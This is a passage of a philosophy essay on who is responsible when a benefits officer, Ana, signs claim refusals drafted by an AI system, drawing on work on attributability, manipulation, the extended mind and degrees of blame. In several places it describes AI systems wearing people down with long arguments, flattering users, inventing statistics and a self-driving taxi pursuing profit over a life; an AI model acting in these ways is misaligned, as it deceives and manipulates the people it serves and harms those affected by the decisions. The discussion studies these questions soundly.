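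We also may not want Ana's values in the decision at all. A claimant shouldn't lose her income because her file went to a strict officer rather than a lenient one. Zeiser allows for this. He says that attributability comes in degrees, and that how much an attributability gap matters depends on how important individual judgement is to the task. If the legislature had made a rule on missing records, and Ana had understood and applied it, we would have little to complain about. But suppose the legislature never made one, and the system learned how to treat missing records from old files. Then the claimant lost her income because of a value that neither the legislature nor Ana had adopted.

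### Whether signing is itself an evaluation

One could reply that Ana did evaluate the refusal, because she signed it. By signing, she showed that she was willing to let a stranger lose her income based on a draft, and that willingness reveals something about what Ana cares about.

This is right as far as it goes, but it matters what she evaluated. People who click "I agree" on a page of software terms accept that the terms bind them, but it would be odd to infer that they think clause 14 is fair. Similarly, the Ana who glanced at the draft judged only that it was good enough to send. That judgement is attributable to her, but the judgement that missing records show recovery is not. She has to answer for herself if a manager asks why she signed without reading, but she has no view of her own to defend if the claimant asks why a gap in the records counted against her.

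Her reliance could also be a considered policy. Suppose she knows that the system makes fewer errors than she does and has decided to follow it on routine files. She then owns the policy and can defend it with the error rates, even though she has no opinion about most of the individual conclusions. That is a respectable position for an officer, provided she doesn't tell claimants that she personally considered their evidence.

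If any signature counted as full endorsement, rubber-stamping would be impossible, because signing would itself count as judging the conclusion. The agency could then turn whatever the software produced into its officers' own conclusions just by having them sign.

### Control without judgement

In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) thinks that even the ability to endorse a tool's values isn't enough. This preprint by an independent researcher hasn't been peer reviewed, so it deserves less weight than Zeiser's article, but it makes a distinction needed to judge Ana's case.

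His main example is also a recruiter. Her firm buys a system that ranks applicants by how likely they are to become a "high performer", as defined by the firm's old hiring records. She can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who made each decision. If asked about the "high performer" standard, she would defend it, listen to objections and perhaps revise it. Yet neither she nor anyone else ever decided that it was the right standard for this job. Walton concludes that she had control but didn't exercise judgement over what he calls the evaluative frame, the aims and standards that the decision depends on.

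He calls the missing act authorship and says it has to happen at five points: choosing what the system is for, setting the standard for a good output, checking the output, accepting it, and standing behind the final version. Someone else can do the first two. A doctor who uses AI to draft her notes didn't invent the standards for clinical records, but her profession set them deliberately and she adopted them when she joined. She then checks each draft against what happened in the room and signs it. The recruiter's firm, in contrast, merely bought a product with a definition of merit built in.

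So it matters whether the Ana who argued challenged the system's question or only argued about how to answer it. If she challenged it and the system persuaded her, Walton would say that she authored that part of the decision even though she got it wrong, because authorship doesn't depend on being right. The Ana who checked verified and accepted the draft, but perhaps no one authored the assumption she shared with it.

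His insistence on an actual act of judgement seems too strong as a general rule. Many people are kind without ever having considered whether to be, and we still call their kindness their own. Smith's account handles these cases better. But a kind person's kindness shows up across her whole life, which is good evidence that it belongs to her. Ana has no such history with a standard that arrived last month in a software update, so it is reasonable to look for a moment when she adopted it.

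### When the AI produced the endorsement

The Ana who argued meets nearly every requirement so far. She identifies with her reasons, the refusal fits her values, and she may even have challenged the frame. But the system talked her into her beliefs, which raises the question of whether her endorsement still counts.

Philosophers have approached this question through cases of manipulation. In one case from Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values her work above nearly everything else. Beth is as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires brainwashers who give her a copy of Ann's values overnight without her knowledge. Beth wakes up, reflects on her new priorities and endorses them as wholeheartedly as Ann does. Mele argues that Ann governs her own life in this respect and Beth doesn't. Since both women now have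 the same values and endorse them equally, the difference must lie in how they acquired them.

Derk Pereboom uses a series of four cases to reach a more radical conclusion. In each, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons that he endorses, and he is responsive to reasons in the usual way.

1. Neuroscientists intervene in Plum's brain as he deliberates, so that he reasons selfishly.
2. They programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and then left him alone.
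3. His family and community trained him so strictly as a child that he came to reason in the same way.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything people do.

Most people don't think Plum deserves blame in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to change the verdict, so Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth either. Michael McKenna starts from the fourth case instead. He argues that if we think the ordinary man there is responsible, we have as much reason to extend that verdict to the first.

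If Pereboom is right, nobody deserves blame for anything, so having used an AI gives Ana no special excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would still allow some of what we do when we blame people, for purposes such as protecting potential victims and repairing relationships. His series of cases is more useful here as a challenge to anyone who wants to excuse Ana because a machine caused her belief. They would need to explain what makes this cause different, since causes outside our control shape all our beliefs, and a colleague's argument would have been one too.

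Mele answers that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess her own values. An argument normally works through that capacity. Ana could compare what the system told her with the file and with things she had cared about for years, whereas Beth woke up with none of her old outlook left to object with. So a belief isn't somebody else's just because an AI produced it. It depends on how the AI produced it, and there are at least four ways that could have happened during Ana's hour.

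She may have been convinced by reasons, in which case a worse argument would not have convinced her. The refusal is then as much hers as if a colleague had persuaded her.

The exchange may have worn her down. Each time she raised a doubt, the system produced six more paragraphs, and after an hour she was too tired to raise the doubts she still had. By then she would have given in to almost any conclusion, so her agreement reflects a decision to stop and is little evidence of how she judged the claim.

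Flattery works differently, because a flattering system tends to agree with what the user already thinks. It might have reinforced the doubts of the Ana who argued. It is a greater danger to the Ana who checked, because she already found the recovery theory plausible and could have asked the system whether she was reading the file correctly.

Finally, the AI may have misled her, say by inventing a statistic that 90 per cent of patients with such gaps have recovered. If she reasoned carefully from that figure, her values and her inference were her own and only the fact was false. Her excuse is then that she didn't meet the knowledge condition. She isn't in Beth's position, because the decision is still attributable to her in Watson's sense, much as it would be if she had acted on a forged letter.

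### What persuades people

Evidence on how AI changes minds helps with the second and fourth possibilities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

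The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points beyond that. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away some of a £1 bonus, and AI raised 14.7 pence more per person for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

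How the AI persuaded people matters more for Ana than how much it persuaded them. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since been coached. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

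The researchers point out that their data fit several explanations, so we can't yet conclude that the AI simply buried people in text. Each extra claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. In either case, people could be responding to reasons. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, and someone who does that hasn't assessed the arguments. Landes and colleagues' experiments on moral advice give some support to this worry, since good reasons moved people no further than no reasons, although absurd reasons put them off.

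Ana's office differs from the research setting. The researchers instructed these systems to persuade, the topics were matters of opinion, and the participants had no file to check. Ana's system may not have been instructed to persuade her, but if it defends its own recommendation for an hour, it could affect her similarly.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An opinion can be a person's own and still fade, so this doesn't show that the original change of mind was fake. But it means the Ana who argued may no longer think the refusal was right by the time the appeal is heard, and the claimant will have had no income in the meantime.

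### Handing over judgement in real conversations

These experiments put a persuader in front of people, but in ordinary use people often go to the AI and ask it to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's Claude during a week in December 2025. They had AI models, rather than researchers, read and classify the conversations. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two are at the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. The findings call for some caution because Anthropic was helping to study its own product.

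The researchers looked for three kinds of conversation: those that could distort a person's picture of reality, those in which she handed over her moral judgements, and those in which she handed over actions that express her values, such as a message ending a relationship. Severe forms were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a fairly loose check.

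Sharma and colleagues distinguish this potential from cases where something visibly went wrong. They found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". They chose to send the messages and had full control over doing so, but disowned them soon afterwards, which is close to what Zeiser and Walton describe.

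Regret is an unreliable sign, however, because most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted moral judgement, but they could have detected one only if the user recognised the distortion and said so in the same conversation. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. So if Ana tells an investigator that her hour with the system was helpful, that is very weak evidence that the conclusion was hers.

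### Signs that she made it her own

Satisfaction and regret are both poor guides. A better test is whether Ana, when asked, can restate the reasons in her own words, say what would change her mind, and defend the refusal without the draft in front of her.

Timing matters for the first of these, because months later she could recite the draft in any version of the case. If the agency asks a few minutes after she signs, the Ana who glanced will probably say little more than "the evidence shows recovery," while the Ana who checked can mention the gap and explain why she thought it meant recovery.

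It is harder for an officer to prepare an answer to the question "What would change your mind?" A good answer would be a letter showing that the clinic had closed, or a record of a hospital admission during the missing months. If she can't think of anything, her conclusion probably doesn't rest on the evidence. The agency can also show her a second file with the same gap and an explanation for it. An officer who understands her own reasoning will treat the two files differently. This second test also helps officers who, like many experienced people, judge well but explain themselves badly.

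For the third, a colleague who hasn't seen the draft could object that the claimant may have been too ill to travel. It's a good sign if Ana answers from the file, or thinks about it and withdraws the refusal, because either way her position depends on her own assessment. Repeating the draft's wording would be a bad sign. The colleague should also ask why a missing record counts as evidence at all, since Walton's recruiter could defend individual rankings without having considered the standard behind them.

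None of this is practical for all 80 files a day, but the agency could pick one file in 20 and spend three minutes on each, which would take 12 of Ana's 400 minutes. An officer who regularly failed would be signing conclusions that weren't hers, though she might still be accountable for signing them. The Ana who argued would probably pass, and her answers would be worth writing down. If her defence rests on a figure that appears nowhere in the file, the agency should find out whether the system made it up.

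## Judging whether the person and the AI count as a single decider

So far we have treated Ana and the system as separate and tested what passed from one to the other. But some philosophers think a tool can be part of a person's mind. If the system is part of Ana's mind, asking whether she relied on it too much is like asking whether she relied too much on her own memory.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head but only about 0.3 seconds on the screen with a button, and players use the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if rotating the shape in one's head counts as part of thinking, rotating it on the screen should too.

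Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street" and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

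One could say instead that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. "The Extended Mind" argues that we would then have to mention the notebook whenever we explained anything he did, which would be as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. Someone could steal the notebook, but Inga could also lose access to her memory by drinking too much.

Not every tool counts. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

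1. He uses the notebook constantly and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed four criteria for counting information stored outside a person's head as one of her beliefs. They called the fourth, that she consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, arguable, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs without noticing. They thought the internet of the time would fail several of the criteria for most people, but allowed that a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might hold some of a person's beliefs for her.

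### Testing Ana's system against the criteria

Ana's system has the first two features, at least at work. In each of her 80 files, she opens the system's draft before reading anything else. The grounds for the draft are less accessible, because Ana can't see why the system chose these documents, whereas Otto can read every page of his notebook.

The three versions of Ana's case differ on the third feature, automatic acceptance. When she only glances at the draft, she accepts it automatically. When she checks it, she does so only in part, and when she argues with it for an hour, she doesn't do so at all. She therefore comes closest to sharing a mind with the software when she only glances at the draft, which is also when she takes the least care.

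This is awkward, because we would warn a careful officer against automatic acceptance. It does Otto little harm because he had a chance to check the address when he wrote it down, which is the fourth feature. Nobody has checked the new draft on Ana's screen, and nobody will if she accepts it automatically. The duty to check also grows with what is at stake, and a wrong refusal would deprive the claimant of her income, whereas a wrong address would only send Otto on a short walk.

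Dropping the fourth feature leads to a strange result. Otto believed the address before he opened his notebook. By the same reasoning, if the system drafts Ana's refusals overnight, she believes at breakfast, before reading them, that a woman she has never heard of has recovered from an illness. Clark and Chalmers ask whether we believe the contents of a page before we read it and decline to give a general answer, but Ana surely doesn't believe this.

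A defender could say that the system is more like the Tetris button than a notebook, because it does some of the thinking instead of only storing the results. For cases like the button, Clark and Chalmers require a two-way interaction in which person and object jointly govern what the person does. That fits the Ana who argued, because her objections changed the draft and each next objection depended on the system's answer, but not the Ana who glanced, who had no effect on the draft. So the Ana who argued meets only the standard of interaction, and the Ana who glanced meets only the standard of trust.

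*Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (Heersmink, 2016) treats this as a matter of degree. How deeply a tool is integrated into someone's thinking depends on, among other things, how much they trust it, whether information flows both ways, how well it is adapted to them, and whether they can use it without thinking about it. A list of pros and cons that they write themselves can extend their moral reasoning, while a professional code of ethics only supports it, because other people wrote the code and information flows one way. By this standard, the draft that Ana glanced at is like the code. The hour of argument involved much more exchange, but she was thinking about the tool throughout, unlike someone using a familiar notebook.

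*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coins the term "midtended" for such in-between cases, where cognition lies between creation that a person steers from within and processes that extend beyond her. The term fits the reasons reached by the version of Ana who argued, since neither she nor the system would have written them alone. But we would still need to decide who is responsible for those reasons.

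Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, consider large language models in light of the extended mind. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further criterion. In the ordinary sense, Otto can maintain his notebook by crossing out a wrong address, whereas Ana can only report a fault and wait for the supplier. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, examine both the trustworthiness of chatbots and people's trust in them. The 1998 criteria require trust but not trustworthiness, so a person could meet them with an untrustworthy tool.

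### One extended agent or two agents

Even if we knew where Ana's thinking stopped, we would still have to settle who made the decision. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate questions. In its notation, A[E] is an agent A extended by a device E, and A+E is a collective of two agents. Its example of A[E] is a taxi driver who always follows her navigation app and could hardly find her way without it. The app isn't autonomous, so the driver isn't collaborating with it, and only the two together form an autonomous whole.

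Ana's system is harder to classify. It does its work before she arrives and would do the same for any other officer, so it seems more like a colleague than the driver's app. But it doesn't set its own aims, and we would have to show that it is an agent before counting it and Ana as A+E.

Telakivi and colleagues adopt three conditions for being a moral agent. The agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and act on that deliberation, with the motivation to do so. They then imagine devices that strengthen or weaken each capacity.

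| Condition | A device that strengthens it | A device that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | A shirt that helps Mari, who has severe borderline personality disorder, to control her impulses | A planning assistant that ends up making Reko's daily decisions for him |
| Moral deliberation | A helmet that tells Riku, who can't read other people's emotions, when he has upset someone | A memory enhancer that feeds Jari vivid memories of things that never happened |
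| Motivation and ability to act | A pump that lifts Lisa's mood when depression stops her from acting on her decisions | A "moral enhancer" whose prompts don't feel like Sari's own, so that she stops wanting to follow them |

Mari, Riku and Lisa become responsible in areas of life where they weren't before, while Reko, Jari and Sari lose some of the responsibility they had. Telakivi and colleagues notice that we draw the agent's boundary differently in the two groups. We readily say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, but we think of Reko as an agent whose device holds him back. They suggest this can be reasonable, because if we are trying to identify a moral agent, whatever supplies the capacities of a moral agent is part of it.

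That may be right about who is an agent, but we can't use the boundary to decide whether someone is responsible, because on this approach we have to find out what the device did to her capacities before we can say whether it is part of her. The approach wasn't designed to assign credit and blame, and it would be unfair if used that way. Ana would get the credit if the system found a hospital letter she had overlooked, because it would count as part of her, but she would have an excuse if it misread a gap, because it would then count as an outside influence.

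The cases still help show what the system does to Ana. Software that reminded her some claimants are too ill to travel would resemble Riku's helmet, because it would let her recognise a reason she tends to miss. Her actual software is more like Jari's memory enhancer, because it gives her a false picture of the claimant. But Jari's false memories spread through his whole life, whereas Ana has one false belief about one file and keeps the capacities of a moral agent.

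Telakivi and colleagues add that how we should judge people like Jari depends on whether they chose to use the device and knew the risks. They also say that opting out gets harder as a technology spreads. Ana uses her system because the agency told her to, and she would probably have to change jobs to stop.

### Systems with nobody at the centre

Perhaps Ana and her software together count as a single decider. Heersmink holds that a combination of people and things is an agent only if it can form intentions and carry them out. Otto and his notebook qualify because Otto's intentions direct the whole. In a large scientific laboratory, people and instruments may produce a result together without a central agent whose intentions direct the whole. Heersmink thinks that at least some such systems, and perhaps most, aren't agents.

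Ana's office looks more like the laboratory. The clinic's records, the engineers' design, the manager's quota and Ana's signature all contributed to the refusal. Ana intended to pay people who were ill, but the arrangement had the opposite result. On Heersmink's view, there is therefore no composite decider to blame unless the agency itself is an agent, which is more a question about organisations than about software.

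Even where an extended agent exists, Heersmink holds only the human at its centre responsible. Apple's maps app, launched in 2012, directed drivers heading for an airport in Alaska onto a taxiway. He would blame the designers and, to some degree, a driver who obeyed, but not the app. Ana has a better excuse than that driver, because the driver could see the taxiway, whereas a draft that cites a gap in the records looks much like any other.

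He also considers a navy ship that hits a rock because of a wrong bearing. If a sailor failed to calibrate his sighting instrument, he may share responsibility with the navigator and the captain. If the instrument malfunctioned and nobody could have prevented it, none of them is responsible. The misread gap looks like a faulty instrument from Ana's position, but more like an uncalibrated one from the manager's, because the agency could have tested the system on files with gaps before using it on claimants.

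### If the system is part of Ana

Clark and Chalmers describe Twin Otto, who wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street, which is the wrong street. They say he believes what he wrote, so the error is in his beliefs as well as on the page. If Ana's system is part of her mind in the same way, the false belief that the claimant had recovered was hers even if she only glanced at the system's output, and "the software got it wrong" would describe her own mistake.

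This wouldn't by itself make Ana blameworthy. Inga could misremember a street through no fault of her own, and we would ask whether she could and should have checked. But it would change what Ana has to answer for. On Angela Smith's account, if the system's treatment of gaps in people's records were Ana's own thinking, it would seem to reflect how little she cares about those people. In fact it reflects an engineer's choice or a pattern in old files, neither of which she could inspect.

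Ana can't inspect the software's workings, and nobody can inspect their own neurons either. But she has had decades to learn when her memory fails her, and she may have had this version of the software for only a few days.

The thesis would also give Ana a new complaint against the software's supplier. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person, and Heersmink compares altering Otto's notebook to altering his memory. If the system is part of Ana's mind, a supplier that replaces the model overnight has changed how she thinks without asking her, much as the dean's brainwashers changed Beth. Anyone who uses extended cognition to blame Ana for the software's mistakes should therefore accept that she may have the same excuse as Beth.

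### If the system is a separate contributor

If the system isn't part of Ana, it may be able to bear some responsibility itself. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, meaning that it can be fitting to judge a system morally for what it did and to disapprove of it. They don't claim that such a system deserves punishment or has to justify itself.

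Altehenger and colleagues compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. On a dark lane he finds a man lying in the road. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, pursues the same goal in the same way and does the same thing for the same reasons. We call Travis ruthless because he is indifferent to the man's life, and Altehenger and colleagues see no good reason to treat Tesber differently.

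Their argument relies on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. Under the theory, an agent is blameworthy if a desire for something bad, or the lack of a desire for something good, explains what it did. To apply the theory to Tesber, they have to show that Tesber can have desires and that a missing desire explains its behaviour.

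On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one thinks will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do whatever it calculates will bring in money. A second theory defines desires by their function, which Tesber's designers can supply. Arpaly and Schroeder hold a third theory, on which an agent desires something for its own sake if representing that thing makes a positive signal more likely in its learning system. Many AI systems learn this way. Only the fourth theory, which defines desires by feelings such as pleasure, leaves it unclear whether Tesber has desires.

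All this depends partly on whether AI systems represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of several leading theories. They treat dispositions to act as a separate matter, and Tesber's desires require both representations and dispositions to act.

The absence of something can explain an outcome only if its presence was a realistic possibility. Crops can fail because the rain didn't come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth, even though that would also have saved the crops. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and it would then have stopped, so the lack of that desire can explain why it didn't. Altehenger and colleagues think this also explains why their theory doesn't blame toddlers and dogs, who couldn't easily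 have had such a desire.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who also worked on *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, argued earlier that robots can't be responsible because engineers give them their goals, which makes them like people who have been manipulated. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would still be ruthless even if a bad childhood or a neuroscientist had made him that way. In the same way, JoJo's cruelty was still his own.

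Even if they are right about Tesber, it doesn't follow that Ana's system is to blame for the refusal. Tesber detected the man and drove on, whereas Ana's system classified the claimant as recovered. Even a system that wanted above all to support sick people might have refused her on that basis, as the Ana who checked did. A system that cared more might have looked for another explanation of the gap, but the refusal alone can't show this. The agency could test the system with files that plainly state that the claimant is still ill. If it recognised the illness and recommended refusal anyway because this closed files faster, it would be much more like Tesber.

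Carissa Véliz argued against AI responsibility in 2021, calling algorithms "moral zombies" after the philosophers' zombie, which behaves like a person but feels nothing. An argument of this kind can start from the claim that someone who had never suffered or feared anything couldn't fully grasp what it means for a sick person to lose her income, and so couldn't take it seriously as a reason. Whether any AI system has feelings is disputed, but nobody has shown that a benefits system does. Altehenger and colleagues can reply that attributability requires only caring, which on their theory doesn't require feelings, but critics will see that as a flaw in the theory.

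Sanctions raise another difficulty. Allan Hanson thinks a person and her tool can be responsible together, and that we punish such combinations by breaking them up, for example by taking away a reckless driver's licence. Heersmink answers that only the driver suffers, because the car doesn't care whether anyone drives it. Artifacts also don't respond to threats of punishment. Engineers can train an AI system with negative signals, and its behaviour may improve, but unless the system minds the signals, this is closer to recalibrating an instrument than to punishing a person.

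This objection doesn't apply to attributability blame, which involves no sanction. Altehenger and colleagues say such blame can still be a protest, show which values we hold, and start a conversation with others about what went wrong. An official who called the system callous might do all of that, but she could do it at least as well by criticising the people who built and deployed the system, who can also do something for the claimant. So even if the system is blameworthy in this sense, somebody else has to be accountable for the harm.

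### Whether the choice changes the verdict on Ana

For accountability, it makes very little difference whether we count Ana and the system as one decider or two. We ask whether she had time to check the system's draft and good reason to trust it, and if the system is part of her, we ask the same about her own first thought. We would use the same quota and error rates to answer in either case. Telakivi and colleagues report a similar view from Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who think the largest open questions about responsibility and autonomy stay the same however we classify such devices.

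Counting the system as part of Ana can change what is attributable to her, but mainly in the case where she only glanced at the draft. If the system is separate, she has to answer only for signing without looking. If it is part of her, the judgement that a gap means recovery is hers too, and we could think worse of her for it. But this harsher verdict treats automatic acceptance as enough for belief, even though she had never accepted the conclusion before and had no effect on the draft. The same reasoning implies that she already believed it at breakfast, so we should reject the harsher verdict and treat the system as separate. In the cases where Ana checked or argued, she came to believe by her own judgement that the claimant had recovered, so the belief is hers whether or not the system is part of her.

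## Grading responsibility and dividing it among several parties

Ana's responsibility for the refusal is a matter of degree, and how responsible she is differs from how responsibility is spread over everyone who contributed. If the system is separate from Ana, giving each contributor a percentage, perhaps 50 for the system and 20 for Ana, confuses these two questions. Nothing guarantees that the contributors' amounts add up to 100.

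### How responsible one person is

Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as something a person either has or lacks, and let only blame vary in degree. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend the theory so that responsibility itself comes in degrees. They describe two friends who each promise to collect someone from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia is depressed and can hardly get off the couch, while Thomas is watching a film he has seen many times. Most of us would blame Thomas more, even though both pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, since each knows that a promise is a reason to go and would leave home if the building were on fire.

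To explain the difference, Coates and Swenson ask how much would have had to change for the person, deciding in the same way, to act on a good reason to do otherwise. A duller film might have been enough for Thomas, while Marcia would have needed a fire or a phone call offering her a million dollars. A possibility is near if it differs from what happened in only a few minor ways. The nearer the possibility of acting on such a reason, the more responsible the person is.

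People also differ in how well they recognise reasons. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop, and both would have stopped if they had noticed a security camera. The possibility of stopping is equally near for both. But Coates and Swenson think Alexandra is less responsible, because someone her age recognises fewer moral reasons and applies them less consistently.

Surprisingly, the proposal seems to make the most careful Ana the most responsible for the refusal. The Ana who argued for an hour might have paid the claim if the system had answered one objection a little less well. The Ana who checked the records would have paid it only if the file had been different, for example if it had included a hospital letter. The Ana who only glanced would have signed almost any draft without an obvious error, such as the wrong name.

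But we can ask the same question about the decision to glance. If Ana would have opened the records had she been slightly less bored, she resembles Thomas. If she would have opened them only if the agency had given her four times as long, she is closer to Marcia. Coates and Swenson also hold that people don't escape much responsibility when their own earlier choices dulled their sensitivity to reasons. If Ana only glanced at the claim, she may therefore be only slightly responsible for misjudging it but highly responsible for not examining it.

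Alex Kaiserman points out a problem with measuring responsibility by nearness. In his example, Alan breaks his diet by eating a slice of cake that Becky has poisoned, and Becky very nearly warns him. This brings the possibility in which he leaves the cake alone much closer, but it doesn't affect how responsible he is for breaking his diet. Similarly, if a colleague who knew that the clinic had closed had almost stopped at Ana's desk that afternoon, Ana would be no more to blame than if the colleague had been on holiday.

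Coates and Swenson could reply that they ignore anyone, such as Garcia in the Zappa case, who stood outside the chain of causes that actually led to the act. That gives the right verdict on Ana's colleague. But we then have to decide which changes count before we can measure how near a possibility is, and much of the disagreement about Ana will be about which changes count.

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that praise and blame depend partly on how difficult an act is and how much the person would have to sacrifice. She objects that even a very fine measure of responsiveness to reasons leaves these factors out. Coates and Swenson had tried to define an act's difficulty for someone by how remote the possibility of her doing it is.

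A possibility can be near even when it is hard to act on. Imagine an officer who stays two unpaid hours most evenings to recheck doubtful files. One evening she is exhausted and goes home, and a wrong refusal goes out. The possibility that she stayed is very near, because she nearly always does, while for a colleague who has never stayed late it is remote. If responsibility depended only on nearness, she would be more responsible than the colleague for not staying. That seems badly unfair to her, because staying was hard and she had already given up far more evenings than anyone could demand.

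Difficulty is also different from sacrifice. The agency's override form is easy to fill in, but doing so takes time. Telling a manager that the new software is unreliable takes almost no time, but some people would find it very hard.

Hannah Tierney adds that two people can face the same difficulty but differ in responsibility because one acts for better reasons. Suppose two officers skip the medical records on the same overloaded afternoon. One does it to get an emergency payment to a claimant who is about to be evicted, and the other does it to leave in time for a football match. The log would record the same short review times for both, so an investigator would have to ask the officers for their reasons.

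It isn't clear how anyone could combine nearness, difficulty, sacrifice and motive into a single grade. An investigator seldom needs one, because she can usually compare people instead. She might judge, for example, that Ana is less to blame than the officer who left for the football, but more to blame than one whose manager had forbidden her to open the records. Such comparisons are enough to decide who needs a reprimand and who needs a smaller caseload.

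### Why responsibility isn't a fixed sum

Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 against the assumption that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that more for one party means less for the others. He compared it to a pie that gets cut into smaller slices as more people sit down, and Kaiserman calls it the "pie fallacy". If the logs showed that the system did nine-tenths of the reasoning, many people would rely on this assumption to infer that Ana has only a tenth of the responsibility.

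A person's responsibility for a harm does not shrink just because someone else is also responsible for it. Suppose an assassin shoots a man dead. Now suppose a second assassin fires at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Dividing a fixed amount of responsibility equally between them would halve the first assassin's guilt, which is absurd because he has done the same thing with the same result.

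Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about a third case, in which the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is as responsible as if he had acted alone, because even a single bullet kills only under certain conditions, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest. Kaiserman replies that the missing vest is only a background condition, whereas the second bullet is a cause. He concludes that each assassin is somewhat less responsible here, because his shot only partly caused the death.

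Even so, Kaiserman denies that the first assassin is less responsible because somebody else is also to blame. If the second shot had come from a gun that fell off a shelf and fired by accident, the first assassin's shot would have contributed just as much to the death, so he would be just as responsible. His responsibility depends on how much his act contributed to the death, how freely he acted and what he could foresee.

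Ana's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on whether the system can be blameworthy, as Altehenger and colleagues think some AI systems can be. If the system left her unable to see the gap, she is less responsible, but she would be equally excused if a stain had covered the relevant page. If she had the time, the records and a reason to doubt the draft, the system's nine-tenths share doesn't excuse her. On Kaiserman's view, though not on Zimmerman's, she may still be a little less responsible than if she had produced the refusal alone, because her signature was only one of the causes.

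The manager can't use Ana's signature as an excuse either. Kaiserman imagines someone who plants a bomb and lights a fuse, which fizzles out. A passer-by who also hates the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if the fuse had worked the first time, but just as responsible as if lightning had relit it. So his responsibility is reduced because his own act turned out not to be enough, not because the passer-by is guilty. In Ana's office, a bad draft can become a refusal without anything unusual happening, because officers with five minutes a file can be expected to sign most of what they receive.

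What counts as unusual depends on the observer. Kaiserman, following J. L. Mackie, holds that we look for causes against a background of whatever we consider normal. In an office where software has drafted the refusals for ten years, people may treat the draft as normal and see Ana's signature as the cause. In the software's first week, the software would stand out. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the refusal and still disagree about how much Ana contributed to it.

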